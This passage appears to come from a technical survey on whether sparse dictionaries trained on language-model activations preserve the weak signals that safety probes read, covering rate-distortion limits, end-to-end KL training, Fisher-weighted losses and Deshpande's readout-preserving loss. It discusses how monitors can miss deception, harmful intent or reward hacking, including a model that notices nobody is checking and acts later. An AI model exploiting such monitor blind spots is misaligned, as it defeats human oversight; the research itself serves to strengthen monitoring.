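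The order in which people add the tasks matters more. Suppose the encoder no longer receives the quantity, only which pair it falls in (0–1, 2–3 or 4–5). This is enough to answer the first question perfectly, but the error on the second is at least one in six, however many bits the encoder uses, because it can't distinguish 2 from 3. Anyone who has kept only a dictionary's sparse codes and later wants to add a monitor could have this problem.

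Tasks can conflict even when they share the same best prediction. In another example, both targets are noisy copies of one fair bit. On half of the inputs, the first target is wrong 5% of the time and the second 45%, and on the other half these error rates are reversed. The encoder knows which half each input belongs to. If only the first target matters and its allowed error is 30%, the minimum rate is 0.34 bits, because the code can make most of its mistakes where the first target is mostly noise. But the second target is reliable on those inputs, so its error rises to 44%. Holding both errors to 30% requires at least 0.53 bits. So two monitors that ideally give identical verdicts can still need a compressed activation to be accurate on different inputs.

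A code may also preserve information its designers didn't ask for, but only if it has spare bits. Furutanpey and Bunte prove that if the input fully determines the target, a message that uses $r$ bits per sample can contain at most $r - R(D)$ bits of information about anything beyond the target, where $R(D)$ is the minimum number of bits the target needs. The smaller the bit budget, the less one can rely on a code to preserve unlisted signals by chance. In the two-bit example, a 1-bit code that gets the relevant bit exactly right has no room for the other one.

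Their experiments with real images show both outcomes. In one, a compressor was trained for 20 broad image categories without using the 100 finer ones. A classifier for the finer categories, trained on uncompressed features, was 41% accurate on the compressed version at one setting. Retraining it on the compressed version raised this to 60%, close to the 63% it could reach without compression. The compressed version therefore still contained the finer distinctions, but the original classifier could not fully use them.

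In the other, a compressor trained on 30 broad categories reduced accuracy on 240 finer ones by more than the allowed five points. Adding the finer labels to the loss fixed this but raised the rate by 35%. The comparison is not entirely clean, because the first compressor also exceeded the allowed drop for the broad categories on the test images.

Furutanpey and Bunte also report a small experiment with two similar birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. The grosbeak has a chestnut patch on its wing. They trained networks to rebuild photographs, with low squared error, from an image classifier's internal features at several depths. The patch became fainter in photographs rebuilt from later layers. At the last block, a new classifier told the two species apart with 93.3% accuracy from the features but only 82.5% from the rebuilt photographs. The original classifier's decisions stayed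 the same throughout.

This resembles a probe that works on $x$ and fails on $\hat{x}$, but the evidence is modest. With only 60 test photographs, the gap amounts to six or seven birds. The original classifier's decisions stayed the same because its remaining layers still read the intact features, not the rebuilt photographs. The experiment shows that features good enough for one task can yield a poor reconstruction for another. It doesn't test whether a reconstruction can preserve a network's decisions while losing information about the birds.

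### What does not carry over to dictionaries

The limits above hold for the best possible codes, which encode long blocks. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) states the theorem for the indirect problem, in which codes approach the minimum rate only as the blocks grow. A dictionary encodes each token separately. For a single normally distributed number, the best 1-bit code leaves 36% of the variance, compared with 25% for ideal block codes. In the example with two components, the weighted errors would then be 5.8 and 0.36 instead of 4 and 0.25. The weighting still preserves the small component, but the exact numbers aren't predictions for a dictionary.

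The theory also allows any encoder and decoder, while dictionaries have simple encoders and most probes are linear, so a code that meets the bound on $I(Y;Z)$ may still be useless to a monitor. Miguet and colleagues call the extra rate due to a restricted encoder the "architecture loss". In their example with normally distributed data, this loss grew as the allowed error shrank, which is a problem for monitors because they need low error rates. Enttsel and Corlay found that learned image compressors were also far from the theoretical limits, and they identify the encoder's limited complexity as the main bottleneck.

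The theory's most serious gap is that it requires a known task. To compute $\bar{d}(x,\hat{y})$, one needs the target, the penalty for each kind of error and the probability of the target given the activation. A team with labelled examples of harmful requests can estimate these, but no team can do so for a form of deception that nobody has seen yet. A code that is optimal for the known monitors may drop the signal of such deception, because it keeps only what those monitors need. Whoever trains the dictionary still has to choose a distortion measure, and one candidate is the change in the model's own outputs, which doesn't require a list of threats.

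## Does preserving the model's outputs preserve what monitors read?

A loss based on the model's predictions penalises a reconstruction error by how much it changes the model's next-token predictions. Dictionaries trained this way reproduce a model's behaviour with fewer latents. But a probe can read signals that hardly affect the next token, and an output loss barely penalises a dictionary for losing them.

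### Training through the rest of the model

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues worried that ordinary dictionaries devote latents to patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) supports this worry. It studied small models and found that most latents in its dictionaries had no causal effect on the model's computation.

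End-to-end training turns the substitution test described earlier into a loss. The model runs twice on the same text, once normally and once with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, which gives two distributions over next tokens, $p$ and $\hat{p}$. The model's weights stay frozen, and the dictionary learns to reduce the KL divergence between the two:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{\hat{p}(v)} .$$

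Braun and colleagues compared three losses, all with an L1 sparsity penalty $S(z)$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary:}\quad & \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(z)\\
\text{KL only:}\quad & \text{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) + \lambda S(z)\\
\text{KL and later layers:}\quad & \text{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) + \lambda S(z) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{k}\|x^{(k)}-\hat{x}^{(k)}\|_2^2
\end{aligned}$$

The last sum compares the two runs' activations at the $n$ layers after the dictionary. Neither of the two new losses compares $\hat{x}$ with $x$. The table shows three dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that preserve the model's predictions about equally well. Its last column gives the reconstruction's average length relative to the activation's, excluding the first token.

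| Loss | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in next-token loss | Training time | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4h 45m | 0.92 |
| KL only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11h 20m | 0.31 |
| KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11h 24m | 0.56 |

The KL-only dictionary needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ordinary one, but took 2.4 times as long to train. Neither doubling the ordinary dictionary's training data nor making the dictionary larger noticeably closed the gap.

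Braun and colleagues added loss terms for the later layers because a reconstruction might lead the frozen model to the same output by a different computation. This seems to have happened with KL-only training, where the model's activations were much further from the originals at every later layer and runs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. With the extra terms, errors in the later layers fell almost to the ordinary dictionary's level, and runs with different seeds learned similar latents. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports a possibly related weakness in methods trained end to end, which were less robust than the paper's own method when the evaluation procedure differed from the one used in training.

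A reconstruction at 31% of the activation's original length would be a problem for a probe with a fixed threshold, but not for GPT-2, which rescales each activation before using it. Resetting the probe's threshold would correct for the length but not for errors in direction. Both kinds of end-to-end dictionary reproduced the activation's direction less accurately than the ordinary dictionary, which had the advantage of more active latents.

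### A short fine-tune

End-to-end training is slow because every step runs the whole model twice and then sends gradients back through it. Developers also can't store activations once, shuffle them and reuse them for several dictionaries. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, avoids most of this cost by training on squared error first and switching to a mixed loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

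$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat{p})\big).$$

The method resets $\alpha$ for each batch so that the KL and squared-error terms are equally large. Fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the rise in next-token loss. On Gemma-2-2B, it took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, but did worse with 20. Fine-tuning on KL alone gave nearly the same next-token loss but a much larger squared error, so the squared-error term is worth keeping.

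A very simple change, a rank-2 correction to the dictionary's weights, produced more than half of the benefit. Much of the output error in an ordinary dictionary therefore seems to have one simple cause. Fixing it improves the model's predictions but seems unlikely to restore many separate weak signals.

Karvonen also ran the *SAEBench* tests, with mixed results. Fine-tuning made L1 dictionaries better at single-latent probing and at editing one fact without changing others, but worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK dictionaries changed less, and their changes were less consistent. Dictionaries trained end to end from the start scored clearly lower on several tests, including fact editing and feature absorption, although their next-token loss was similar. Karvonen suggests that they may represent the model's real computation in a form that doesn't score well on these tests.

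### Better outputs from a worse reconstruction

A dictionary can also preserve outputs better without being trained on them. *RESAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that much of a later layer's activation is predictable from an earlier layer's. It fits a linear map with a constant from one selected layer to the next, $x_{\text{later}} \approx A\,x_{\text{earlier}} + c$, and trains the later dictionary, still with a squared-error loss, only on what the map fails to predict. It rebuilds the later activation by applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the later dictionary's output.

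In one experiment, dictionaries trained with the new method replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once. They explained less of the activations' variance than ordinary dictionaries at every sparsity level (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%), but gave better next-token predictions when each dictionary received the original activations. When later dictionaries instead received activations already changed by earlier replacements, the new method predicted better only with 160 or more active latents per layer. On Gemma-2-9B, it roughly halved the rise in next-token loss when later dictionaries received these changed activations. A dictionary can therefore explain less variance than another but better preserve the model's outputs.

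Probes on a few latents also improved, with five-latent accuracy on Gemma rising from 86.5% to 90.1%, though none of the tasks tests a safety property. A monitor would also have to read several of these dictionaries together, because a signal that appears early and carries forward unchanged would be mostly missing from the later dictionary's latents.

### Output error as a weighted squared error

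When reconstruction errors are small, the KL divergence is approximately a squared error that weights some directions more than others. Let $g_v$ be the gradient of $\log p(v)$ with respect to $x$, which describes how the log-probability of token $v$ responds to a small change in the activation. Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x} = x - e$ changes that log-probability by about $-g_v\cdot e$. The average of these changes, $-\sum_v p(v)\,g_v\cdot e$, is zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The KL divergence therefore has no first-order term, and the second-order term is

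$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p(v)\,(g_v\cdot e)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top G\,e, \qquad G = \sum_v p(v)\,g_v g_v^\top .$$

$G$ is the Fisher information matrix of the model's prediction. Ordinary squared error is $e^\top e$, which weights all directions equally.

The approximation works well for small changes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared it with the actual KL divergence in 99 cases across 11 models and found a median ratio of 1.000, ranging from 0.948 to 1.224. The approximation also predicted which latents of a Pythia-410M dictionary would change the output most when set to zero, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Ranking latents by how strongly they were active gave 0.896. Picozzi found that predictions based on $G$ get worse as changes get larger, so the formula is only a guide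 for a whole reconstruction, which can miss a tenth or more of the activation.

The weights differ widely between directions. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that changes of equal length could differ in their effect on the model's loss by a factor of up to 1,000.

Earlier, a feature of strength $a$ was worth a latent only if $a^2 > \lambda$. Under an output loss, leaving out a feature with direction $d$ costs about $\tfrac{1}{2}s\,a^2$, where $s = d^\top G\,d$ is the output's sensitivity to that direction. The condition becomes

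$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,a^2 > \lambda .$$

With $\lambda$ still at 2, the weak feature with $a^2 = 1.44$, which ordinary training drops, is worth 14.4 if $s = 20$, so the dictionary keeps it. The strong threat feature with $a^2 = 25$ is worth only 0.25 if $s = 0.02$, so the dictionary drops it. With an output loss, whether the dictionary keeps a signal can therefore depend more on how much the model uses it than on how strong it is.

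Karvonen's mixed loss is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top(I + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha G)\,e$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so it penalizes error in every direction. But the number of active latents is limited, so the extra weight on sensitive directions still leaves fewer latents for the others.

No published dictionary seems to use $G$ to weight its training loss. Olmo and colleagues came closest by changing how TopK chooses latents. Their method adds a bonus for latents whose removal would change the model's loss most, as estimated from the gradient. They kept squared error as the training loss because they found gradients in the loss unstable and compute-intensive. In GPT-2 small, their dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as TopK ones and preserved next-token predictions slightly better. However, their method needs the actual next token to choose latents, and a monitor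 on live text may not have that token yet. Picozzi also reports improved dictionary learning, but that method uses statistics of the latents to adjust the decoder's training steps and doesn't weight errors by their effect on the output.

Training on outputs doesn't necessarily give latents with stronger effects on outputs, either. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the latents of end-to-end dictionaries had no stronger effects than those of ordinary dictionaries. According to Olmo and colleagues, Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end dictionaries reach their low loss by using regions of activation space that the model's activations don't normally occupy. That would fit the very short reconstructions in Braun's experiment.

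### When a small KL protects a probe

For a fixed probe with weights $w$, the dictionary changes the score by $w\cdot e$. If every direction has at least some effect on the output, so that $G$ has an inverse, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(w\cdot e)^2 \;\le\; (w^\top G^{-1} w)\,(e^\top G\,e) \;\approx\; 2\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat{p})\; w^\top G^{-1} w .$$

A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small change in the score only if the output is sensitive to the directions the probe reads. In the simplest case, $w$ has length 1 and lies along an eigenvector of $G$ with sensitivity $s$, and the score can change by at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}/s}$. With a KL divergence of 0.01, the score can change by up to 0.1 if $s = 2$ and up to 1 if $s = 0.02$. If harmful and benign examples are 1 apart along $w$, the dictionary could erase the difference between them when $s = 0.02$.

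Braun and colleagues saw a direction disappear in this way at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. It was the main direction along which the activations vary. Except at the first token, the activation's component along this direction had a correlation of only 0.26 with the same component of the reconstruction from their dictionary with later-layer terms. The ordinary dictionary preserved the component well. The component had little effect on the model's output. Replacing it with the value from an unrelated text changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions. Nobody has linked this direction to a safety property, but a probe that relied on it would work on the activation and mostly fail on the reconstruction.

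Something similar could be true of harmful intent in ordinary training text. In a web page about chemistry, the next word may be much the same whether or not the author wants to hurt someone, even if the model represents that intent. Rare signals still contribute little to the average loss, and an average can also hide damage to a specific behaviour. Deshpande's alternative dictionaries had a slightly lower KL divergence than ordinary ones, but larger errors on a name-completion task in all three paired runs.

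### A truth probe in Gemma 2

Tiwari and colleagues' main experiment compares what a probe reads with what drives the model's answer. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct received factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and replied "True" or "False". The probe, a known truth direction at layer 20, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The dictionary was an ordinary Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents.

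The probe ranking ordered latents by the alignment $|w\cdot d_i|$ between the probe's weights and each latent's direction. The output ranking ordered them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each latent's strength. At cutoffs of 16, 50, 100 and 200, the two rankings shared only 11% to 14% of their top latents, though that is far more than chance would give.

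They then subtracted groups of latents from the activation and let the model finish its answer. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's score, however, shifted more when the probe-only latents were removed (24%) than when the shared ones were (5%). On held-out statements, the difference in flips was smaller, at 12% versus 8.5%.

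Some of the paper's other measurements show how the choice of loss would matter here. The table compares the 16 shared latents with the 16 latents most aligned with the probe.

| Latents removed | Share of the activation's length removed | KL divergence | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 shared | 5.7% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 16 most aligned with the probe | 13.9% | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Squared error grows with the square of the length, so an ordinary loss would penalise losing the probe's latents about six times as heavily as losing the shared ones. Losing the probe's latents shifts its score three times as far as losing the shared ones, but an output loss would penalise it only half as heavily. On these numbers, training a dictionary only on outputs would do less to preserve the latents this probe reads most.

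That conclusion is an inference, because Tiwari and colleagues didn't train any dictionaries. They studied one model, one layer and one property, and measured sensitivity on a True/False task rather than ordinary text. The small overlap also makes the probe and the model's behaviour look more separate than they are. Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model does use what the probe reads. The alignment ranking ignores whether a latent is ever active. When they chose 16 latents by their actual contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, more than removing the shared set did. Removing the top 16 latents in the gradient ranking flipped only 5%, so the gradient isn't a reliable measure of influence either.

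Nobody seems to have published a direct test. It would involve training an ordinary dictionary and an output-trained one on the same model with the same L0, then comparing how fixed and refitted safety probes perform on their reconstructions.

### Do only the signals that drive behaviour matter?

A defender of output losses could argue that monitors exist to prevent harmful behaviour, and that a signal that influences no output can't cause harm. This is a good argument for monitors of the model's behaviour. A model that hardcodes test answers presumably uses some internal signal to do so, and a dictionary trained with an output loss on transcripts of this behaviour should preserve that signal. Such training might also recover part of the reward-hacking margin that the Qwen3-8B dictionary lost to its error term.

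The argument is weaker when the monitor reads what the model recognises. In DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, a request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers, especially in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply, and the harm signal the monitor needs then has little effect on the response.

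An output-trained dictionary might keep this signal if its training text contained enough ordinary refusals. The signal would affect the model's output in those refusals, so a latent could learn it and then also respond to jailbroken prompts. Web text contains few refusals, so the training text may matter as much as the loss.

Another problem is that end-to-end training counts effects on later tokens only within the same passage, which was 1,024 tokens long in Braun's experiments. A model might notice early in a long task that nobody is checking its work and act on this only much later. If the training passages never include the later action, the loss is computed as if what the model noticed had no effect on its output.

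## Can a loss preserve many linear readouts at once?

An output loss protects the signals that the model itself uses, but a monitor needs the signals that a probe can use. A loss can target those directly by penalising a dictionary when a probe refitted on its reconstructions makes different predictions from the original probe. Deshpande's *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) does this at once for a very large family of linear readouts, which are the predictions that linear probes make from the activations. The basic version needs no labels. On GPT-2 small, it changed probes' predictions about 11% less than ordinary dictionaries that reconstructed equally well. But nobody has tried it on a safety property, and it showed no benefit in a small test on ordinary labelled tasks.

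### One matrix for every probe

Take a group of $n$ tokens and stack their activations as the rows of a matrix $X$. A target $y$ is a list of $n$ numbers that a probe should predict, such as 1 for each token from a harmful request and $-1$ for the others. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe, finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\|Xw-y\|_2^2 + n\lambda\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The second term keeps the weights small, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the sparsity penalty of earlier sections.) The best weights have an exact formula, and multiplying them by $X$ gives the probe's predictions:

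$$Xw = K_X\,y \quad\text{with}\quad K_X = X\,(n\lambda I + X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

The matrix $K_X$ is the ridge prediction operator. It doesn't depend on $y$, so this one $n\times n$ matrix gives the best ridge probe's predictions for every possible target. The reconstructions $\hat X$ have an operator of their own, $K_{\hat X}$. Refitting the probe on them changes its predictions for a target $y$ by $(K_X-K_{\hat X})\,y$, and the squared length of this change is the target's distortion:

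$$d(y) = \|(K_X-K_{\hat X})\,y\|_2^2 = y^\top A\,y, \qquad A = (K_X-K_{\hat X})^2 .$$

The eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues are the targets that the dictionary damages most.

To get a single number for training, one has to decide how much each target counts. The task prior does this through the matrix $\Sigma_y = \mathbb{E}[yy^\top]$, where the average runs over the targets one cares about. The readout distortion is the average of $d(y)$ over those targets:

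$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}[d(y)] = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_y A) .$$

The isotropic prior counts all targets equally, so $\Sigma_y = I$ and $D^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $K_X-K_{\hat X}$. A structured prior gives some targets more weight.

Researchers had already used such operators to compare neural networks. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines the distance between two networks as the largest difference between their ridge predictions over all targets of limited size. The formula it computes adds up the differences over a full set of perpendicular targets, so it gives an upper bound on that largest difference. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) interprets the same formula as an average over random targets, and shows that several popular similarity measures are averages of this kind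 with different penalties on the weights. It also allows some targets to count more than others, which is the idea behind a task prior. Deshpande then turned the comparison into a training loss for dictionaries.

Readout distortion differs from the excess risk described earlier in two ways that matter for monitoring. It measures how much predictions change, whether or not they get less accurate. It also compares predictions on the same tokens the probes were fitted to, so it doesn't test how well a probe generalises. In the DeepMind experiment on harmful intent, nearly all the damage appeared on new kinds of prompts.

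The distortion is useful only if the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough. Deshpande uses groups of 128 tokens, so without a penalty, a probe with 768 weights, one for each number in an activation, could fit almost any 128 labels perfectly from the activations or from a poor reconstruction of them. Both operators would then be close to the identity matrix, and the distortion would be close to zero for nearly any dictionary. Deshpande therefore sets $\lambda$ so that the diagonal entries of $K_X$ average 0.25, which makes the probe about as flexible as one with 32 free weights.

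### Equal error, different readouts

Deshpande proves with a two-dimensional example that squared error and L0 don't determine which readouts survive. Suppose two tokens have activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $n\lambda = 1$. One dictionary reconstructs them as $(1.5,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$. Both use one latent per token and have a squared error of 0.25.

On the original activations, the ridge probe predicts half of each target value, so both diagonal entries of $K_X$ are 0.5. Stretching a token to 1.5 raises its entry to $1.5^2/(1.5^2+1) = 0.69$. A target that is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second therefore has distortion $0.19^2 = 0.037$ under the dictionary that stretched the first token and zero under the one that stretched the second. These distortions swap for a target that is 0 on the first token and 1 on the second.

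The two dictionaries also tie on readout distortion if all targets count equally. Only a prior that favours one of the tokens can break the tie. If one reconstruction is better than another for some targets and worse for others, each has the lower expected distortion under some prior. An isotropic loss can therefore lower the average distortion while making a particular monitor's readout worse.

### Which directions the loss keeps

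To see what the new loss favours, suppose a reconstruction can use only $r$ directions, the same ones for every token. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the total squared size of the group's activations along their $i$-th principal direction. Under squared error, leaving out that direction costs $\sigma_i^2$. The operator $K_X$ has one eigenvalue for each direction,

$$q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+n\lambda} ,$$

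and the operator of a reconstruction with $r$ directions has at most $r$ non-zero eigenvalues. By a classical theorem on approximating matrices (Eckart–Young), the distortion is then at least the sum of the omitted $q_i^2$. Keeping the $r$ strongest principal directions achieves this minimum. With an isotropic prior, leaving out a direction therefore costs

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+n\lambda}\right)^2 .$$

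The table shows both costs for $n\lambda=1$.

| $\sigma^2$ | Cost under squared error | Cost in readout distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

The penalty for omitting a direction levels off near 1 as the direction gets stronger, because a probe can already read a strong direction almost perfectly, so more strength barely helps. But omitting a stronger direction is still always penalized more than omitting a weaker one. With an isotropic prior and a fixed number of directions, minimizing the new loss therefore keeps the same directions as minimizing squared error.

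A structured prior can change which directions are worth keeping. In the simplest case, the targets it gives more weight to line up with the principal directions, and leaving out direction $i$ adds a loss of $\omega_i q_i^2$, where $\omega_i$ is the prior's weight on that direction. Suppose there is room for only one of two directions, a protected one with $\sigma^2=1$ and an ordinary one with $\sigma^2=9$ and a weight of 1. Keeping the protected direction is better if $0.25\,\omega > 0.81$, or $\omega > 3.24$. With a weighted squared-error loss, as in the earlier example of two components sharing a bit budget, the weight would have to be above 9.

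The advantage over squared error disappears for very weak signals. A direction with $\sigma^2=0.1$ would need a weight above 98 to displace the one with $\sigma^2=9$, compared with 90 under weighted squared error. When $\sigma^2$ is well below $n\lambda$, the readout distortion from dropping a direction scales with the square of $\sigma^2$, so the loss favours the stronger of two weak directions more than squared error does. This matters because weak signals are the best available explanation for the harmful-intent losses. Reducing $n\lambda$ to 0.1 would lower the required weight to about 4, but if $\lambda$ is too small, the probes can fit anything.

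A real dictionary can choose different latents for each token, so these results are only a guide to its behaviour. The dictionaries Deshpande trained with the isotropic prior on synthetic sparse data departed from the predicted allocation. Readout distortion fell in all ten runs, by a median of 15.5%, and NMSE rose by a median of 12.4%.

### The training loss

In outline, the loss adds the readout distortion to the usual squared error:

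$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE} + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_g\|(K_{X_g}-K_{\hat X_g})\,Y_g\|_F^2}{\sum_g\|K_{X_g}Y_g\|_F^2} .$$

The sums run over groups of tokens $g$. The columns of $Y_g$ are targets, and the denominator is the total squared size of the original predictions, so the fraction gives the relative change. BatchTopK enforces sparsity. For the isotropic prior, training draws 16 random targets per group at each step. This amounts to giving the tokens random labels and testing whether a probe would fit them the same way from the reconstruction as from the original activations.

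Sixteen targets give a noisy estimate of the gradient. Deshpande compared these estimates with exact gradients and found almost no bias, but the average of 256 independent estimates was about 14% off. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of estimates averaged, so a single estimate would be off by roughly twice the size of the gradient. Training can average out this noise over many steps, though more targets per step might help.

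The squared-error term has to stay because readout distortion ignores rotations. The operator can also be written as

$$K_X = XX^\top(XX^\top+n\lambda I)^{-1},$$

so it depends on $X$ only through the dot products between activations. If a dictionary output every activation rotated by the same matrix $Q$, these would stay the same:

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top .$$

If a reconstruction rotated all the activations in the same way, refitting a probe would rotate its weights to match and leave its predictions unchanged, so the readout distortion would be zero. But a fixed probe might do no better than chance, and the model's later layers would receive vectors they couldn't use. Deshpande proves that if the prior gives every target some weight, rotations and reflections are the only reconstructions with zero distortion. Boix-Adserà and colleagues had proved the same for their distance.

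A small squared error, on the other hand, does guarantee a small readout distortion. With an isotropic prior,

$$D \;\le\; \frac{\|X\|+\|\hat X\|}{n\lambda}\;\|X-\hat X\|_F ,$$

where $\|X\|$ is the largest $\sigma_i$. The extra term is therefore useful only because a sparse dictionary can't make its squared error very small. It influences which errors remain.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Deshpande used a set of short training runs to choose $\gamma = 1/32$, the smallest value that reduced readout distortion by at least 10% while increasing NMSE by no more than 1%. For the main experiment, Deshpande trained three new pairs of dictionaries at block 8 on 100 million tokens each. The two dictionaries in a pair started from the same random weights and were trained on the same tokens in the same order, but only one used the new loss. Deshpande evaluated them on 16,384 tokens that were not used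 in training or in choosing $\gamma$.

The table compares the new dictionary in each pair with the ordinary one. The last two columns come from putting the reconstructions back into GPT-2.

| Pair | Change in readout distortion | NMSE ratio | Output KL ratio | Name-completion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.6% | 0.998 | 0.991 | −2.39 points |
| 2 | −11.4% | 0.997 | 0.974 | −0.88 points |
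| 3 | −10.8% | 0.999 | 0.978 | −1.51 points |

Readout distortion fell by about the same amount in all three pairs, while reconstruction was, if anything, slightly better. L0 differed by at most about 0.01. So a dictionary can protect readouts better than an ordinary one does without worsening reconstruction or sparsity, but apparently not much better, since nearly nine tenths of the distortion remains. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the reduction grew to about 24%, but the NMSE rose by about 7%.

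The reduction persisted when Deshpande evaluated with groups of 64 or 256 tokens, shuffled groups, and larger or smaller values of $\lambda$. Single pairs gave similar reductions, just over 10% at block 4 of GPT-2 and 9.1% at block 8 of Pythia-160M. An attempt with JumpReLU dictionaries failed because about half of the latents died and the dictionaries missed their sparsity target. It is unclear, then, whether the loss would work for such dictionaries, which include those in Gemma Scope.

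The method requires little extra compute. A training step took 7.9 milliseconds instead of 6.5, or 21.3% longer, and needed almost no extra memory. These times exclude running the language model and collecting activations, which both losses require, so the increase in total time is smaller in percentage terms, and far smaller than the increase from end-to-end training.

Whether a simpler loss would be enough is still an open question. Such a loss could multiply the squared error by fixed weights computed once from the activations. Deshpande tried two such schemes. Weights that equalised the variance of all directions increased readout distortion by 12% to 13%. Weights taken from the rank-limited theory changed it by less than 1%. But those dictionaries had lower reconstruction error than the $\gamma=0.25$ dictionaries, so the comparison wasn't fair, and a later attempt to match the errors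 failed.

In that attempt, the dictionaries with fixed weights had an NMSE about 10% lower than the ordinary dictionary, even though the ordinary one trains directly on squared error. This suggests that ordinary training was well short of the best reconstruction it could reach, at least in these short runs of 25 million tokens.

### Which readouts improve?

An average reduction of 11% could mean a small improvement for every target or a mixture of gains and losses. Deshpande checked this with 4,096 random targets per group of tokens, counting a difference only if it exceeded 5% of the ordinary dictionary's average distortion. The new dictionary was better for 67% to 69% of the targets and worse for 9% to 10%, and the remaining differences were within the 5% threshold.

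For a particular safety probe, the odds may be less favourable than this. A random target on 128 tokens is a mixture of all 128 eigenvectors of the difference between the two dictionaries' distortion matrices, so its result tends to be near the average. A real property may depend on only a few of these eigenvectors, and every group had some on which the new dictionary was clearly worse. Which targets improved also depended mostly on the training run, so we can't conclude from one run that a certain kind of readout is safe in the next. About 33% of the random targets improved in all three pairs, compared with the 32% expected if the pairs were independent.

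The theory bounds the distortion of each individual target, but only weakly. Under an isotropic prior, the distortion of any target of length 1 is at most $D^2$. The average over a full set of 128 perpendicular targets is $D^2/128$, so a single target could have 128 times the average distortion without violating the bound.

The isotropic loss spreads its protection over the readouts that ordinary text supports, so it also does little to preserve rare signals. A threat feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 would appear in only about one group in 80. In all other groups, it is absent from the operators, so the random labels don't train the autoencoder to preserve it.

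### Where the method made no difference or did harm

The name-completion test in the table, known as indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small chose the right name on 99.7% of the 2,048 prompts. With the new dictionaries, it was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points less accurate than with ordinary dictionaries, even though its predictions on ordinary text were slightly closer to the original model's. The loss is designed for probes that are refitted to the reconstruction, so it doesn't guarantee the performance of the model's later layers, which stay fixed, or of an existing monitor that won't be retrained.

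A result on Pythia-160M is more worrying for monitoring. Deshpande trained a pair of dictionaries on 25 million tokens and tested them on 113 labelled classification tasks, grouped into 60 families of related concepts. With probes on five latents, the new dictionary's average AUROC was 0.004 lower, and the difference was negative in all ten repetitions of the probe training. The loss is tiny and comes from a single pair of dictionaries, and about half of the families improved slightly. But it shows that better readouts don't automatically give cleaner latents.

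The new term depends only on the reconstruction, so there was little reason to expect it to produce cleaner latents. Such a loss has the same value for any two codes that give the same reconstruction, by Gupte and colleagues' rotation argument.

The same experiment also refitted probes on the full reconstruction, where the method should have helped, but the differences were again close to zero. This is the closest thing so far to a test on real monitoring tasks. Lower readout distortion on random targets didn't lead to better detection. The tasks may have been easy enough that the ordinary reconstruction already kept what the probes needed, or the method may have improved readouts that none of the 113 tasks measures. The result may also reflect a difference between the test, which used logistic regression on held-out examples, and the loss, which compares ridge regressions on the examples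 they were fitted to.

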